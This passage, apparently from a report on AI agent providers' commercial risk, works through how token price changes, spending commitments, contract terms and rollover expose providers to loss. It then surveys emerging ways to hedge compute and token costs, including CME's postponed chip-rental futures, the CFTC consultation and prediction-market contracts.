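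A provider can't safely promise its buyers more notice of a price change than it gets from its model supplier. Gemini 4 Carbon doubled in price three weeks after customers got access, so a provider that had promised its buyers 90 days' notice would have paid the higher price itself for more than two months.

### Commitments to the model developer

A provider can also try to fix its own costs. Developers and cloud companies give discounts to customers that commit to a minimum level of spending. Suppose the provider in the example commits to $200,000 a year for three years and gets 20% off the list price. In the first year, this buys exactly the tokens it needs, which would cost $250,000 at list price. In scenario A, it needs only $100,000 of discounted tokens in the second year and $50,000 in the third, but still has to pay $200,000 each year. It would spend $600,000 over the term, compared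 with $437,500 at list price without a commitment.

A percentage discount doesn't protect the provider against a price increase either. If the list price doubles, the discounted price doubles too, and $200,000 buys half as many tokens. Only a guaranteed price per token for a named model would help, and that is of little use once the developer withdraws the model or the buyer wants a better one.

With reserved capacity, the provider commits to paying for a certain amount of computing whether it uses it or not. If it reserves enough for two million tasks a year to cope with busy periods but handles only one million, it pays twice as much per task as it would at full use. It could use more of that capacity if its customers were busy at different times of day.

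The length of these deals matters as much as the price. If the buyer signs for three years and the developer guarantees its price for only one, the provider carries the risk of a price increase for the other two. If the provider commits to buying tokens from the developer for three years and its buyer leaves after one, the provider owes another $400,000 for tokens it may not need. To avoid both problems, the provider can guarantee the buyer a price only for as long as the developer guarantees its own, and set later prices through a formula or a review.

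Rollover creates a similar mismatch in the buyer's contract. Suppose the buyer pays for a million tasks in the first year but uses only 600,000 because its staff are slow to adopt the agent. Without rollover, the buyer loses $200,000 of prepaid work. If the credits roll over, the provider does the remaining 400,000 tasks in the second year, at that year's costs. This saves the provider $50,000 in scenario A but costs it an extra $200,000 in scenario C. The provider could limit the risk by letting credits roll over for only three months.

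### Short terms with renewal options

A one-year contract that the buyer can renew twice can leave the provider worse off than a three-year one, depending on the renewal price. If the buyer can renew at $0.50, it will leave in scenario A, when rivals become cheaper, and the provider will have earned only $150,000. In scenarios B and C, the buyer will renew both times, and the provider's result will be the same as in the three-year contract. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the provider loses about $254,000 on average, compared with $50,000 under the three-year contract.

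If the two companies set a new price at each renewal, the provider avoids most of the loss, but the buyer no longer knows what it will pay in the second and third years. Setting the renewal price by a formula with a cap would tell the buyer the most it could pay, and the provider could charge a fee for this protection, as insurers do.

### Can anyone hedge these costs?

Airlines protect themselves against expensive fuel by buying contracts that pay out when its price rises. A provider with a fixed-price contract might want the same protection against rising token prices. A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. Most of the planned AI futures would settle in cash, so nobody would have to deliver computing.

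The exchange company CME wants to offer futures on the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* lists a contract size of 730 chip-hours, or one month of one chip, with monthly contracts up to 36 months ahead, which would be long enough for a three-year agreement. But CME has twice postponed the launch, originally planned for 5 October 2026. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026) reports that on 4 November CME agreed to give the US regulator, the CFTC, at least another 60 days, so trading is unlikely to start before early 2027.

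The regulator doubts that the underlying prices are reliable. CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that companies mostly rent chips through private deals, that prices differ greatly between sellers and regions, and that a few large sellers might be able to influence an index. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the request received more than 100 responses. One came from the head of Compute Desk, who warned that traders could manipulate indexes based on short-term rentals. Compute Desk has an interest in the outcome because it is working with a rival exchange.

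Some smaller markets already exist. Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026) reports that Ornn offers hedges on computing costs under an exemption. On the prediction market Kalshi, people can bet on whether the average rent for a chip will exceed a certain level in a given month. Kalshi's volume in these contracts was $4.4 million up to 27 July, and its rival Polymarket's was $285,000, according to figures from the research firm Allium cited in Roberts' *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (2026). By comparison, more than $70 billion of oil futures trade each day. Two days before a Kalshi contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the final value.

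A bet of this kind is also a crude hedge. In early August, a contract that paid $1 if the H200 averaged more than $5 an hour cost 30 cents. It would pay the same $1 whether the average was $5.01 or $10, even though renting the chip would cost almost twice as much at $10.

The larger problem for most agent providers is that they buy tokens, not chip-hours. *AI Inference Hedging Infrastructure*, by noblefx, makes this point about corporate buyers. The two prices can move in opposite directions. Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* reports that the H100 rent implied by Kalshi's contracts rose from about $1.70 an hour in March to about $2.75 by the summer. Ramp's token price was falling over the same period. A provider that had bought chip futures in March would have made money on them while its tokens got cheaper. If rents fell and a developer raised its token prices, the provider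 would lose money on the futures and pay more for tokens.

Token futures would be a closer match, but they are still at the proposal stage. The CFTC mentions a stated volume of tokens as a possible basis for a contract, and a lobby group asked it in October to allow token futures (EconoTimes). A Shanghai exchange has also proposed a product linked to tokens, according to *we’ll soon be able to trade AI token futures* (2026). The Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie told Roberts that he expects banks to dominate trading in private computing swaps, which two parties can tailor to their needs. A large provider might be able to arrange a swap that follows the price of the models it uses.

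Chip futures would be more useful to companies that rent or own the chips. *The future of AI is an AI futures market* (Semafor) gives the example of CoreWeave, which rents out chips and would want protection against falling prices. A model developer that rents chips could lock in part of its costs and might then be willing to guarantee token prices for longer. An agent provider that runs an open-weight model on rented chips could use the futures directly. However, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (Chmiel, 2026) warns that they may not track the price of a different chip or region. The futures would also cover only the chip hours the provider had expected to need. If its agents used twice as many tokens per task, it would need roughly twice as many hours and would pay the market price for the extra hours.
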